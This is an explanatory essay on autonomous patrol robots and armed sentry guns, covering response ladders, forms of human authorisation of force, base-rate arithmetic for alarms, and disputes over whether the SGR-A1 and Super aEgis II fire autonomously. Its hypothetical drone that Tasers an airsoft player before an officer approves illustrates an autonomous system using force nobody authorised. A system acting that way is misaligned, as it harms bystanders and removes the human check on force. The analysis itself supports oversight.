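# Autonomous patrol systems that escalate on ambiguous signals, and when a human must authorise force

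## How a patrol system escalates

An autonomous patrol system is one or more machines that watch an area and react to what their sensors detect without a person directing each action. Examples include wheeled robots in car parks, drones, cameras with image-recognition software, and armed sentry posts. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 legal survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses a common definition of a robot as a machine that senses, processes what it has sensed, and acts on the world. At the time of the survey, police in several countries already ran robot patrols, but robots still rarely used force.

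Escalation means moving to a more forceful or less reversible response, such as from watching a person to challenging them, or from challenging them to firing. The hard cases start with an ambiguous signal, a sensor reading that fits both a threat and something harmless. For example, a long dark object under someone's arm at night could be a rifle or an umbrella. The system must choose how to respond, and one option is to continue the patrol.

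### From sensor to response

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, describes every weapon of this kind as a sequence of sensor, analysis and force. An unarmed patrol robot follows the same sequence but ends with a milder response. It helps to divide the analysis step into two parts, because they fail in different ways. The first is a classifier, software that labels a sensor reading (for example, "person" or "rifle"). The second is a decision rule, which turns the label into a response.

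Ambiguity starts at the sensor because it measures a proxy for what its designers want to detect. An anti-personnel mine, for example, is meant for people, but a common type detects only pressure, so anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms sets it off. Article 36 calls the pattern of sensor data that represents a target a "target profile", and notes a trade-off between narrow profiles, which miss real targets, and crude ones, which include the wrong things. Cameras have trouble with darkness, glare and people half hidden behind shelves. In *SafeGuard ASF*, Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid factory guard that their company, Strike Robotics, is developing. They attribute most of its failed trials to the detector missing people or hazards in extreme light or behind obstructions.

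A classifier measures resemblance, so it can misidentify an object even with a clear view. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) put a printed picture of a fire extinguisher where a real one should hang and ran the image through a commercial recognition service, which labelled it "fire extinguisher" at 94%. The score was in a sense correct, because the picture did look like a fire extinguisher. A replica rifle poses the same problem, and a sharper camera would, if anything, raise the score. The label "rifle" also does not indicate what the holder intends to do.

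A patrol system's decision rule tends to discard uncertainty. Canh and colleagues published an intruder rule with three conditions: the person is in a restricted zone, the time is outside permitted hours, and the person is not on the list of authorised staff. To check the list, the software converts a person's appearance into 512 numbers, compares them with stored records, and counts a similarity of 0.7 or higher as a match. An employee who scores 0.69 because he has half turned from the camera therefore sets off the same alert as a stranger who scores 0.10. The right threshold depends partly on how common real intruders are.

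Then comes the response, which can itself be a way of collecting evidence: the system can put a question to the person and see what happens. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, spell out a rule of this sort for a robot dog that looks after older people at home. It is a care robot, and a security guard faces different people, but few designers publish their timing in such detail. Four signs carry weights: a fall 0.55, distressed speech 0.50, prolonged lying 0.35, prolonged eye closure 0.25. The software adds up whichever signs are active, with a ceiling of 1. Any one sign is enough to make the robot stop, turn its light yellow and play the question "Are you okay?" The total then fixes how long it waits before it raises the alarm:

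| Total weight | Wait for an answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 60 seconds | lying with eyes closed (0.60) |
| 0.70 to below 0.90 | 40 seconds | a fall, then closed eyes (0.80) |
| 0.90 and above | 20 seconds | a fall, then prolonged lying (0.90) |

The first example, lying still with closed eyes, also describes sleep, so Meng and colleagues chose weights that let these two signs trigger a check without shortening the wait.

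If no answer comes in time, the alarm goes off. Treating silence as a sign of an emergency is reasonable in the home of someone who may be unconscious. Silence is much weaker evidence in a warehouse, where a person who does not answer may be deaf, may have headphones on, or may not understand the language. Even in the home, the speech software listens for "okay" as the all-clear, so it may well miss a mumbled "I'm fine". New signs can bring the deadline forward, but only a command can delay or cancel it. Evidence of a fall lapses after 30 seconds and the total drops to zero, but the countdown continues. Meng and colleagues checked all this in 105 automated trials and 25 that a single researcher acted out. The trials confirm that the timers work as written, but they could not show how often the robot would raise a false alarm (an alarm about a threat that is not there) with a real resident.

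### The response ladder

The responses available to a patrol system can be ranked from the mildest to the most forceful. Each has been used or tested at least once.

1. Record. Some police patrol robots log the number plates of passing vehicles.
2. Alert a person. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2025 paper on robots that explain themselves, a robot patrols a hospital rehabilitation unit and sends an alert to all staff phones when, for instance, a patient is on the floor.
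3. Challenge aloud. The humanoid of Canh and colleagues walks up to an unknown person and issues a spoken challenge. It also alerts human guards, who decide whether to intervene.
4. Summon police. The nearest published test is *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), in which a patrol robot placed simulated phone calls, sent e-mails and set off a siren once its software had flagged an anomaly. A real call to the police would need little more than a real number.
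5. Use less-lethal force, meaning force that should stop a person without killing. Police outside the United States have used robots that carry pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs, according to Isaacs and colleagues.
6. Use lethal force. In 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it. Officers took that decision, and the robot carried it out.

Human police have long used ladders like this. The National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009), from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, gives a typical one with five levels: the officer's presence, the voice, bare hands, less-lethal weapons and lethal force. Most patrol robots and drones can't take someone by the arm as an officer can, so beyond the loudspeaker their only options are to send for people or use a weapon. Escalation also isn't always gradual.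 Officers may pass from one level to another within seconds, as the National Institute of Justice notes, and a program need not stop at each level on the way up.

Delay is a further difficulty at the fourth rung. In the *Embodied Hazard Mitigation* tests, the patrol robot took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds to turn an image into an alert or explanation. In 25 seconds a person can put an object down, pick up another one or leave, so the alert may describe a scene that has since changed.

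A phone call to the police ranks high on the ladder, even when the robot that makes it is unarmed, because the officers who respond carry guns and have their own steps for escalating. Isaacs and colleagues observe that calls for police service can end in force or arrest even where this does harm and leaves the original problem unsolved. The call is also harder to take back than a siren, because officers already driving towards "a man with a gun" expect to find one. The doubt in the original reading is easily lost as well. An engineer would treat a classifier score of 60% as a weak hint, but a dispatcher may pass it on as a plain report.

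A case from Chula Vista, California, shows the value of a human check at this point. Police received a report of a man waving a gun. An operator watching video from a police drone recognised the "gun" as a lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed. This is a single anecdote that flatters the drone programme. Without the operator, though, the officers would have had to judge whether he was armed face to face, and people get this wrong too. Colledanchise cites a case in Sweden in which three officers shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun.

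### Three ways to place a person in the chain

Colledanchise also offers a hypothetical scenario that isolates the problem. A group of airsoft players, who shoot plastic pellets at each other from replica guns, train in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and a police officer sends in a reconnaissance drone before any human responder. The drone searches the building until its camera picks up a woman shooting at a man with a rifle. It then fires its Taser at her, although she has done nothing worse than play a game on someone else's property.

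The scenario leaves out whether anybody approved the shot. The same drone and alarm can operate under three arrangements.

Under prior approval, a person must approve each use of force before it happens. The drone sends its video to the officer and waits for her decision. She may notice the bright plastic tip on the barrel, or the six other people in goggles, and refuse, or she may agree with the classifier's assessment and approve. If she does not answer, the drone does not fire the Taser.

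Under supervision with veto, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. The drone signals that it will fire in, say, ten seconds. The officer has the same video and the same doubts, but now she has to decide and press a button within that time. If the officer is on the radio to a colleague and doesn't respond in time, the drone shocks the woman.

Under advance permission, a person sets the conditions and the system then acts alone. Before launch, the officer authorises use of the Taser against anyone who shoots at another person inside the building. The woman meets this condition, so the system fires the Taser, and nobody looks at the video until afterwards.

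These forms of authorisation differ largely in what happens when the drone hears nothing from a human. Suppose the radio link fails as the drone turns the corner. Under prior approval, the drone doesn't fire, which is right here but could be terrible if the rifle were real. Under supervision with veto, it fires unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire when it loses contact. Under advance permission, the lost link makes no difference. The care robot of Meng and colleagues also uses supervision with veto, but the person under observation holds the veto, whereas the airsoft player has none.

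These arrangements also have other widely used names. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into "human in the loop" (force only on a human command), "human on the loop" (a human can override) and "human out of the loop". The last is close to advance permission, although "out of the loop" hides the person who set the conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that a person switches on such a weapon without knowing whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The person or vehicle in front of the sensor triggers the strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which covers war but not policing, militaries now use almost all such weapons under the supervision of a live operator who can intervene. Human Rights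 Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects autonomous weapons to be used in law enforcement as well.

The boundaries between these arrangements are not sharp. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but supervises too little to make much difference. This can happen unintentionally when one person supervises too many robots. Some scholars cited by Isaacs and colleagues foresee one officer in charge of dozens of robots, and an officer with forty video feeds and ten seconds to decide has little real chance to use a veto. *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (2026), a study of security staffing at oil sites, caps the number of robots per human supervisor on the ground that decisions to escalate need human oversight.

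The arrangement can differ from rung to rung, so one robot can work under all three. It might record under advance permission, issue a spoken challenge unless a guard cancels it, and call the police only after a guard approves. Whether a robot "has a human in the loop" therefore depends on which response is meant.

### Four failures

When a patrol system does harm, people tend to say it "made a mistake", which can mean any of at least four different failures. The airsoft building can illustrate each one.

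A patrol system can escalate because its software misclassifies a signal. In Colledanchise's scenario, the software classifies a replica as a rifle and a game as an attack. The remedies are better evidence or a person who looks before the drone acts.

A system can also classify correctly and respond too strongly. The players were trespassing. If the drone had labelled them as trespassers and still fired the Taser, its perception would have been correct and the fault would have been in its decision rule, which a better camera would not fix. Canh and colleagues make a similar distinction when scoring their trials, with a separate category for correct detection followed by a poor response, though their examples are late alerts and inefficient routes, not excessive force.

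A patrol system can also fail by using force that nobody authorised. Suppose the rifle is real, the woman is trying to kill the man, and any officer would have approved the Taser, but the drone fires before the officer has replied. Even if the outcome is good, the system has failed, because the same defect could also make it fire at an airsoft player. It lacks a working interlock, a physical or software barrier that blocks an action until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. The officer in the scenario sent a "reconnaissance" drone, which suggests she did not expect it to shoot, but the text does not make this clear.

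Last, the system may fail to respond to a real attack. The classifier may not report the threat, which is called a miss. Or it may report the threat correctly, but the alert is lost in a broken link or appears on a screen that nobody is watching. Meng and colleagues guard against some of these failures by running each alert channel separately, so that a fault in one does not block the others.

Each of the four failures can have several causes. The US military's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons listed human error, software errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of these could produce any of the four. To tell afterwards which failure occurred, an investigator needs a record of what the system registered, which rule it applied and what any person told it to do. The robot dog keeps a timestamped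 log of this kind. Without such a log, an investigator who finds a woman on the floor with Taser barbs in her jacket cannot say whether the classifier was wrong, the rule was too harsh, the interlock failed, or an officer looked at the video and pressed yes.

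## The arithmetic of acting on an uncertain alarm

The factory guard that Canh and colleagues describe treats a person as known staff at a similarity score of 0.7. Whether that threshold is sensible depends on how common intruders are and on how bad it is to stop an employee compared with missing a thief. The score reflects neither factor, but a short calculation can account for both.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

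Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of probability in the courtroom, gives this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

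The prior odds are the odds that a threat is real before the evidence arrives. For a patrol system, they come from the base rate, the share of its observations that are real threats. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not.

In an invented example, a camera system at the entrance to a large site scans 1,000 people a day. One person in 10,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous person turns up about once every ten days. The system raises an alarm for 95% of dangerous people (its sensitivity) and for 1% of harmless people (its false-alarm rate). The guards therefore receive about 10 false alarms a day, or about 100 over ten days, along with about one true alarm in the same period.

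The odds of a person being at the gate start at 1 to 9,999. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 95 to 9,999 after the alarm, which is about 1 to 105, or a probability of 0.94%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a medical example: when a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, only about 1% of the positive results from a 99% accurate test are correct. The usual mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the share of harmless people who set off an alarm (1%) with the share of alarms that harmless people set off (99%). It is also a mistake to call the alarm worthless, because it has raised the probability of a threat about 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%. That is a good reason for a guard to walk over and look.

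Catching every dangerous person would barely help, because only 0.99% of the camera's alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that figure to 8.7%. Axelsson found the same imbalance in computer security, where software scans activity logs for signs of a break-in. He assumed a small installation with a million log entries a day, 20 of which came from real intrusions. Even with perfect detection, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and two thirds at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

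Detectors rarely get that low. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, puts most machine-learning intrusion detectors at a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100, with an occasional one at 1 in 1,000. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), typical systems have "false alarm rates" above 90%, and many reach 99%. These figures are compatible because Erbacher counts the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, while the higher figures give the share of alarms that are false. A buyer who reads "1% false alarms" in a brochure needs to know which one the maker means. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows analytically that even a sensitive car alarm with a low false-positive rate will seldom point to a real collision, because collisions are so rare. The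 same arithmetic applies to patrol robots, but the rates may not, because none of this work measured them.

### The same detector in a different place

Suppose the same camera is moved from the gate to a locked storeroom at three in the morning, and 1 in 100 of the people it films there is dangerous. With no change to the hardware, 49% of its alarms are now correct.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the formula round and asks how strong a signal must be before an alarm is right a given share of the time. If the base rate is π and the desired share is α, the likelihood ratio must be at least

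α(1 − π) / ((1 − α)π)

At a base rate of 1%, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time and 891 to be right nine times in ten. At the gate, where the base rate is 1 in 10,000, it needs a ratio of 9,999 to be right half the time. Pollanen studies the risk scores that American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. For violent re-arrest, with a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and the published evidence suggests that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

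The base rate also affects what a classifier's confidence score means. Suppose designers trained a rifle detector on pictures of which half showed rifles, and it gives a man at the gate a score of 99%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a formula for converting such a probability to a new base rate, assuming that rifles and harmless objects each look the same in both settings. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the 99% becomes 0.98%. The corrected number is more accurate, but the correction does not help the detector tell rifles from umbrellas. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged.

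### The threshold for acting

The decision to respond depends on more than the 0.94% probability. If responding takes little effort and does little harm, and a miss would be a disaster, it may be right to respond to an alarm that is almost certainly false. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let C_false be the cost of acting against a harmless person, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real threat alone, each measured against what the right response would have cost. Acting is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

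p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the response is a call to the police, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a call about a harmless person. The threshold for calling is then a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%, which is odds of 1 to 10. The alarm at the gate gives odds of only 1 to 105, so the system needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10.5 before the call is justified.

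Not everyone accepts that a high enough probability justifies acting against a particular person. In the debate over criminal trials, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gardiner's view that proof should rule out every relevant way of being wrong, and that a possibility can be relevant without being probable. On this view, an officer who faces a figure with a rifle must rule out that the rifle is a replica, however rare replicas are in that district. The cost rule doesn't require this. It is best read as a minimum, because a response below its probability threshold does more harm than good even by the rule's own measure.

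### A stricter alarm

One way to reach 9.1% is to make the camera harder to set off. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how people and machines pick signals out of noise, describes the price. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, explain that it measures accuracy (how well an observer tells signal from noise) separately from bias (how readily the observer says "signal"), and that it applies to a person, a machine or the two together. Changing the cut-off changes only the bias. If the scores of harmless and dangerous people follow bell curves of equal width, the invented camera's possible settings look like this:

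| False-alarm rate | Dangerous people detected | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 37% |

The strictest setting easily meets the threshold, but it misses four in ten dangerous people. The bell curves probably also make it look better than it is, since replica rifles would still score above a cut-off that excludes umbrellas.

The standard theory also suits patrol work poorly because it sorts every event into either signal or noise. A woman with a pellet gun in an abandoned building is trespassing and perhaps frightening people, but she is not attacking anyone. Parasuraman and colleagues propose a fuzzy version of the theory, in which an event can be a signal to a degree. Axelsson makes a related point about his own calculation, which is that intrusions come in many kinds, so a yes-or-no alarm hides distinctions that matter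 for the response.

### Silence, and a second pair of eyes

The other way to reach the threshold is to collect more evidence. Suppose the system plays a spoken challenge and the person does not answer, and that 90% of intruders and 30% of innocent people would stay silent. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, which raises the probability of a threat from 0.94% to about 2.8%. That is still far below the 9.1% needed to call the police. On these numbers, ignoring a direct order is much weaker evidence of a threat than it seems to a guard on the spot.

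Suppose a person reviews the video before anyone calls the police. She confirms 95% of real threats and 5% of false alarms, so her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 19. It raises the probability of a real threat to about 15%, which is enough to justify the call. If the reviewer is instead a colleague who confirms 95% of real threats but also half of all false alarms, the ratio is 1.9, and the probability after his "yes" is still under 2%. If the person at the gate has also ignored the challenge, the probability reaches only 5%.

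The difference is large over a year. The table below counts a call about a harmless person as one unit of loss and a missed threat as ten.

| Policy | Calls about harmless people | Threats missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | 0 | 36.5 | 365 |
| Call on every alarm | 3,650 | 1.8 | 3,668 |
| Call if the careful reviewer agrees | 182 | 3.6 | 218 |
| Call if the credulous reviewer agrees | 1,825 | 3.6 | 1,860 |

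The site would do better to switch the system off than to run it with the credulous reviewer. However, the two reviewers look identical on an organisation chart, and either could be described in a brochure as a human who approves every call.

The ratio of wrongful calls to misses depends on who passes the camera as well as on how bad each error is judged to be. In the table, the careful reviewer's policy treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrongful call, but it produces about fifty wrongful calls for each miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about courts, where a 90% standard of proof does not guarantee nine wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, since the actual ratio depends on who is tried.

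The reviewers differ in how independent their judgements are of the camera's. Two pieces of evidence are independent in this calculation if, given whether the threat is real, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The careful reviewer's 5% error rate therefore has to hold for the people the camera has already misjudged. If she wrongly suspects 5% of ordinary passers-by, she will almost certainly do worse on a queue of men carrying long umbrellas under their arms, and only her error rate on that queue matters here. That rate is higher still if she sees the label "rifle, 94%" before she looks at the picture. Experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement without adequate checking, have measured how far such a label sways a reviewer. A human check adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent, so a reviewer who always agrees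 with the camera has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and adds none.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse systems in which an automatic alarm prompts a person to take a closer look. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises their finding that the pair may outperform the person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. If a designer sends the reviewer many weak alarms and relies on her to catch the errors, the pair can perform worse than she would alone.

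### Each rung has its own threshold

The 9.1% applies to one response, the call to the police. A wrongful alert to a guard costs a minute of his time, and a wrongful shot can cost a life, so one cut-off cannot serve both. With invented cost ratios, the rungs of a response ladder might look like this:

| Response | Cost of a wrongful response : cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a guard | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
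| Challenge aloud | 1 : 200 | 0.5% |
| Summon police | 1 : 10 | 9.1% |
| Use less-lethal force | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Use lethal force | 9 : 1 | 90% |

At a probability of 0.94%, the alarm at the gate justifies an alert and a challenge. If the careful reviewer says "yes", it justifies a call. If the person has also ignored the challenge, and that silence is independent of the reviewer's error, the probability reaches 35%, which is still too low for a Taser. The 9 to 1 ratio for lethal force is the one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate criminal conviction, and many people would set it higher for a killing without trial.

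The ratio of 1 to 10 for a call to the police may be too low, because armed officers might shoot someone. A ratio of 1 to 2 would put the threshold at 33%, which the combined evidence from the camera and the careful reviewer would not meet.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, which divide patients into three groups: those too unlikely to be ill to be worth testing, those the doctor should test, and those so likely to be ill that the doctor should treat them without testing. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. By the same reasoning, if we ignore the cost of the review itself, the careful reviewer is worth consulting about a call to the police when the probability of a threat is between about 0.5% and 66%. At lower probabilities the call would not be justified even if she said there was a threat, and at higher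 ones it would be justified even if she said there was none. For the credulous reviewer the range is 5% to 50%, so he is not worth consulting about an alarm with a 0.94% probability of a threat.

By the same test, the spoken challenge cannot justify calling the police, because silence cannot raise the probability of an intruder from 0.94% to above the threshold. An answer can still be useful. On the same assumptions, 10% of intruders and 70% of innocent people would answer, so an answer lowers the probability to about 0.14%, and the guard can turn his attention elsewhere.

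### Sensors that fail together

Designers often promise reliability by requiring two cameras to agree, or several suspicious signs to appear together. If a second camera with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate were independent of the first, agreement between them would raise the probability at the gate to 47%. But cameras that hang side by side and run the same software will often make the same mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its agreement has a ratio of 1.9, the same as the credulous reviewer's, and the probability stays under 2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nearly the same example, in which two cameras are trained on one spot from a similar angle and the second recording adds nothing once the first has recorded someone who looks like the defendant.

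In 1964 Los Angeles police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for robbery because they matched a description: a black man with a beard and a moustache, a white woman with a blond ponytail, and a yellow convertible. At the prosecutor's request, a mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of these features and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple. The Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict in 1968, partly because the features are linked, since men with beards tend to have moustaches. A patrol rule that multiplies the frequencies of a hood, dark clothing and a brisk walk on a winter night repeats the error, because cold weather makes all three more common. Meng and colleagues allowed for such a link when they set their robot dog's weights for lying down and closed eyes.

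Even independent signs mislead if the system can choose which ones to count. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches for 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10³⁵. But a system that flags anyone who shows *any* 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, because the average resident shows five by coincidence. Correlation between the signs makes the problem worse, because a thousand correlated readings provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

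The remedy is to look for evidence from sources that fail for different reasons. For example, an umbrella that a camera misidentifies will not cause a door sensor to report a forced lock.

### What a delay costs

Waiting for more evidence gives a real attacker more time. Let D be the harm that the wait adds if the threat is real, on a scale where a wrongful call counts as 1 and a miss as 10. For the alarm with a 0.94% chance of being real, the expected harm is 0.99 from calling at once and 0.094 from ignoring the alarm. Waiting for the careful reviewer and following her verdict has an expected harm of about 0.054 + 0.009D. Waiting is therefore the best choice as long as D is below about 4.5, which is nearly half the harm of a complete miss.

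Suppose instead that a microphone has picked up gunfire and the probability is 50%. Calling at once now has an expected loss of 0.5, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.275 + 0.475D. Waiting is better only if D is below about 0.47, a tenth of the earlier figure. This partly answers the complaint that human approval is too slow. For weak alarms, which will be nearly all of them, there is usually time to ask for approval, and the case for skipping the check is strongest when the evidence is already good.

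*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a computer network in which few users are hackers and derives the optimal time for the operator to wait after a signal before acting. Because the exact solution is hard to use, the paper also offers a "myopic" policy that is simpler to implement. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than acting on the Bayesian probability alone or after a fixed number of alarms. The method could transfer to patrol systems, but the waiting times do not, because a gunman does more harm than a hacker in a few extra minutes.

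### Unknown rates and people who adapt

All the numbers for the gate were invented, and a real operator would struggle to replace them with measured ones. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements, but measuring a very low base rate means waiting for attacks. If a site has seen 1,000 people a day for three years without an attack, its records are compatible with any rate from zero up to about 1 in 365,000. At the top of that range, an alarm from the invented camera would be correct about once in every 3,800 alarms. At a lower rate it would be correct less often, but nobody knows how much less.

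The harms are even harder to weigh because they fall on different people. A missed burglary hurts the site owner, but a police visit prompted by a false alarm hurts the visitor. Even with faultless software, if the owner counts that visit at a tenth of its true harm, the threshold drops from 9.1% to 1%. The alarm alone, at 0.94%, then almost justifies a call without review.

False alarms may also fall more heavily on one group than another. Pollanen's 2026 paper includes a simplified model of two groups who offend at the same rate, one of which the police watch more closely. Innocent members of the closely watched group collect more recorded "risk factors", such as past arrests, so a flag on one of them is less likely to be right. In one worked example the gap was sixfold. A patrol system that uses stop-and-search records would presumably have the same problem, though one that detects only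 shapes and movements would not necessarily.

Finally, likelihood ratios describe how people behave before they learn the rule, and intruders who know that silence counts against them will answer. If only 30% of intruders stay silent, the same share as among innocent people, silence has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a threat. If the figure falls to 10%, silence becomes a sign of innocence, and a system that still treats it as a threat will pick out people who are deaf or confused. Intruders can also exploit false alarms. Axelsson repeats an old piece of security lore that the time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the working day, when the guards have heard so many false alarms that they no longer get up.

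## What makers and operators say their systems do unaided

The careful reviewer in the last section could stop a wrongful call because the hypothetical system waited for her answer. Real products differ in which responses need a person's approval. Most public information comes from the companies that sell the systems and the armies that use them. This information is better evidence of what a machine can do than of how its owner routinely runs it.

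In its survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, found only three models of armed sentry: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. Each is a gun turret that finds and tracks people through ordinary and infrared cameras. They resemble the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, but they fire smaller rounds and usually at people. Their software looks mainly for body heat and movement, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. SIPRI suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name, because in current use the machine keeps watch and a person takes over once it has found somebody.

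### The SGR-A1's disputed automatic mode

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean manufacturer, completed the SGR-A1 in 2006. It was intended for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide between South and North Korea. South Korea's Commerce Ministry promised a robot that could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire a machine gun when it detected suspicious movement, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* also reports an acoustic device whose tone makes intruders nauseous.

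*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a turret that uses cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software to pick out a person up to two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The turret can then play a spoken warning, and its software recognises signs of surrender, such as a dropped weapon and raised hands. If the intruder does not surrender, the machine gun can fire on him from up to 800 metres. Published detection ranges vary, and *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* (Tom's Hardware) puts the colour camera's range at 500 metres.

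The larger disagreement is about who fires. Velez-Green believes that the SGR-A1 can work under supervision with veto. Part of his evidence is a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green infers that the robot must be able to make that decision. This is weak evidence, since an engineer whose gun had no automatic mode might say the same thing about how such guns ought to work. Velez-Green also cites a report that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and several news outlets. It is unclear how many of these had their own sources, and any that only repeated another's report add little evidence.

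Samsung denied that its robotic guns could fire on their own. In 2007 it said that a person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots watch automatically but cannot fire automatically. SIPRI likewise reports that the gun can only alert an operator, who takes control, speaks to the intruder over the gun's audio link and decides whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

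Velez-Green replies that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. If so, Samsung would deny having the mode whether or not it existed, and its denial is almost no evidence either way. Its sales literature, quoted by IFSEC Global, may be slightly better evidence that the mode doesn't exist, because it calls the system "remote controlled" when a company selling to armies would have some reason to advertise an automatic mode.

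The two sides may also be describing different things. A computer that can aim a gun could presumably also close the firing circuit, unless something prevents it. Samsung's description of its key fits two designs. If the key physically breaks the circuit, it is an interlock, and no software change would let the gun fire on its own. If the key only signals to the program that an operator is present, an automatic mode might need only a software update.

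The gun's rule for identifying an enemy is also poor at distinguishing refugees from attackers. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the system presumes that anyone who enters the DMZ is hostile, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code. Velez-Green confirms the presumption and defends it on the ground that the zone contains no civilians, since most refugees from the North leave through China. But StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reports that most of the people whom the South detects and warns off are North Koreans trying to escape. If so, attackers are a minority of the people in front of the gun, and raised hands are a better test than the access code, which a refugee is no more likely to know than a commando.

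Accounts of the gun's service are just as inconsistent. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (Dunnigan, 2008) reports that South Korea halted a plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ with sensors and armed robots after the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops in a year-long test. Velez-Green writes that the SGR-A1 was being tested in the DMZ from 2010 and that several units were reportedly in operation. SIPRI notes that the 1953 armistice bans weapons from the zone and concludes that neither Korean model has ever served there. It adds that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017. Guns posted just south of the DMZ might explain some of these differences.

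### Customers who asked for a lock

The South Korean firm DODAAM says its Super aEgis II can fire alone, so there is no comparable dispute over this system. SIPRI reports that the original design carried out every step without a person, including a spoken interrogation and warning. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes it as a gun that detects and fires at people autonomously out to three kilometres. Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing" as a feature of an earlier model.

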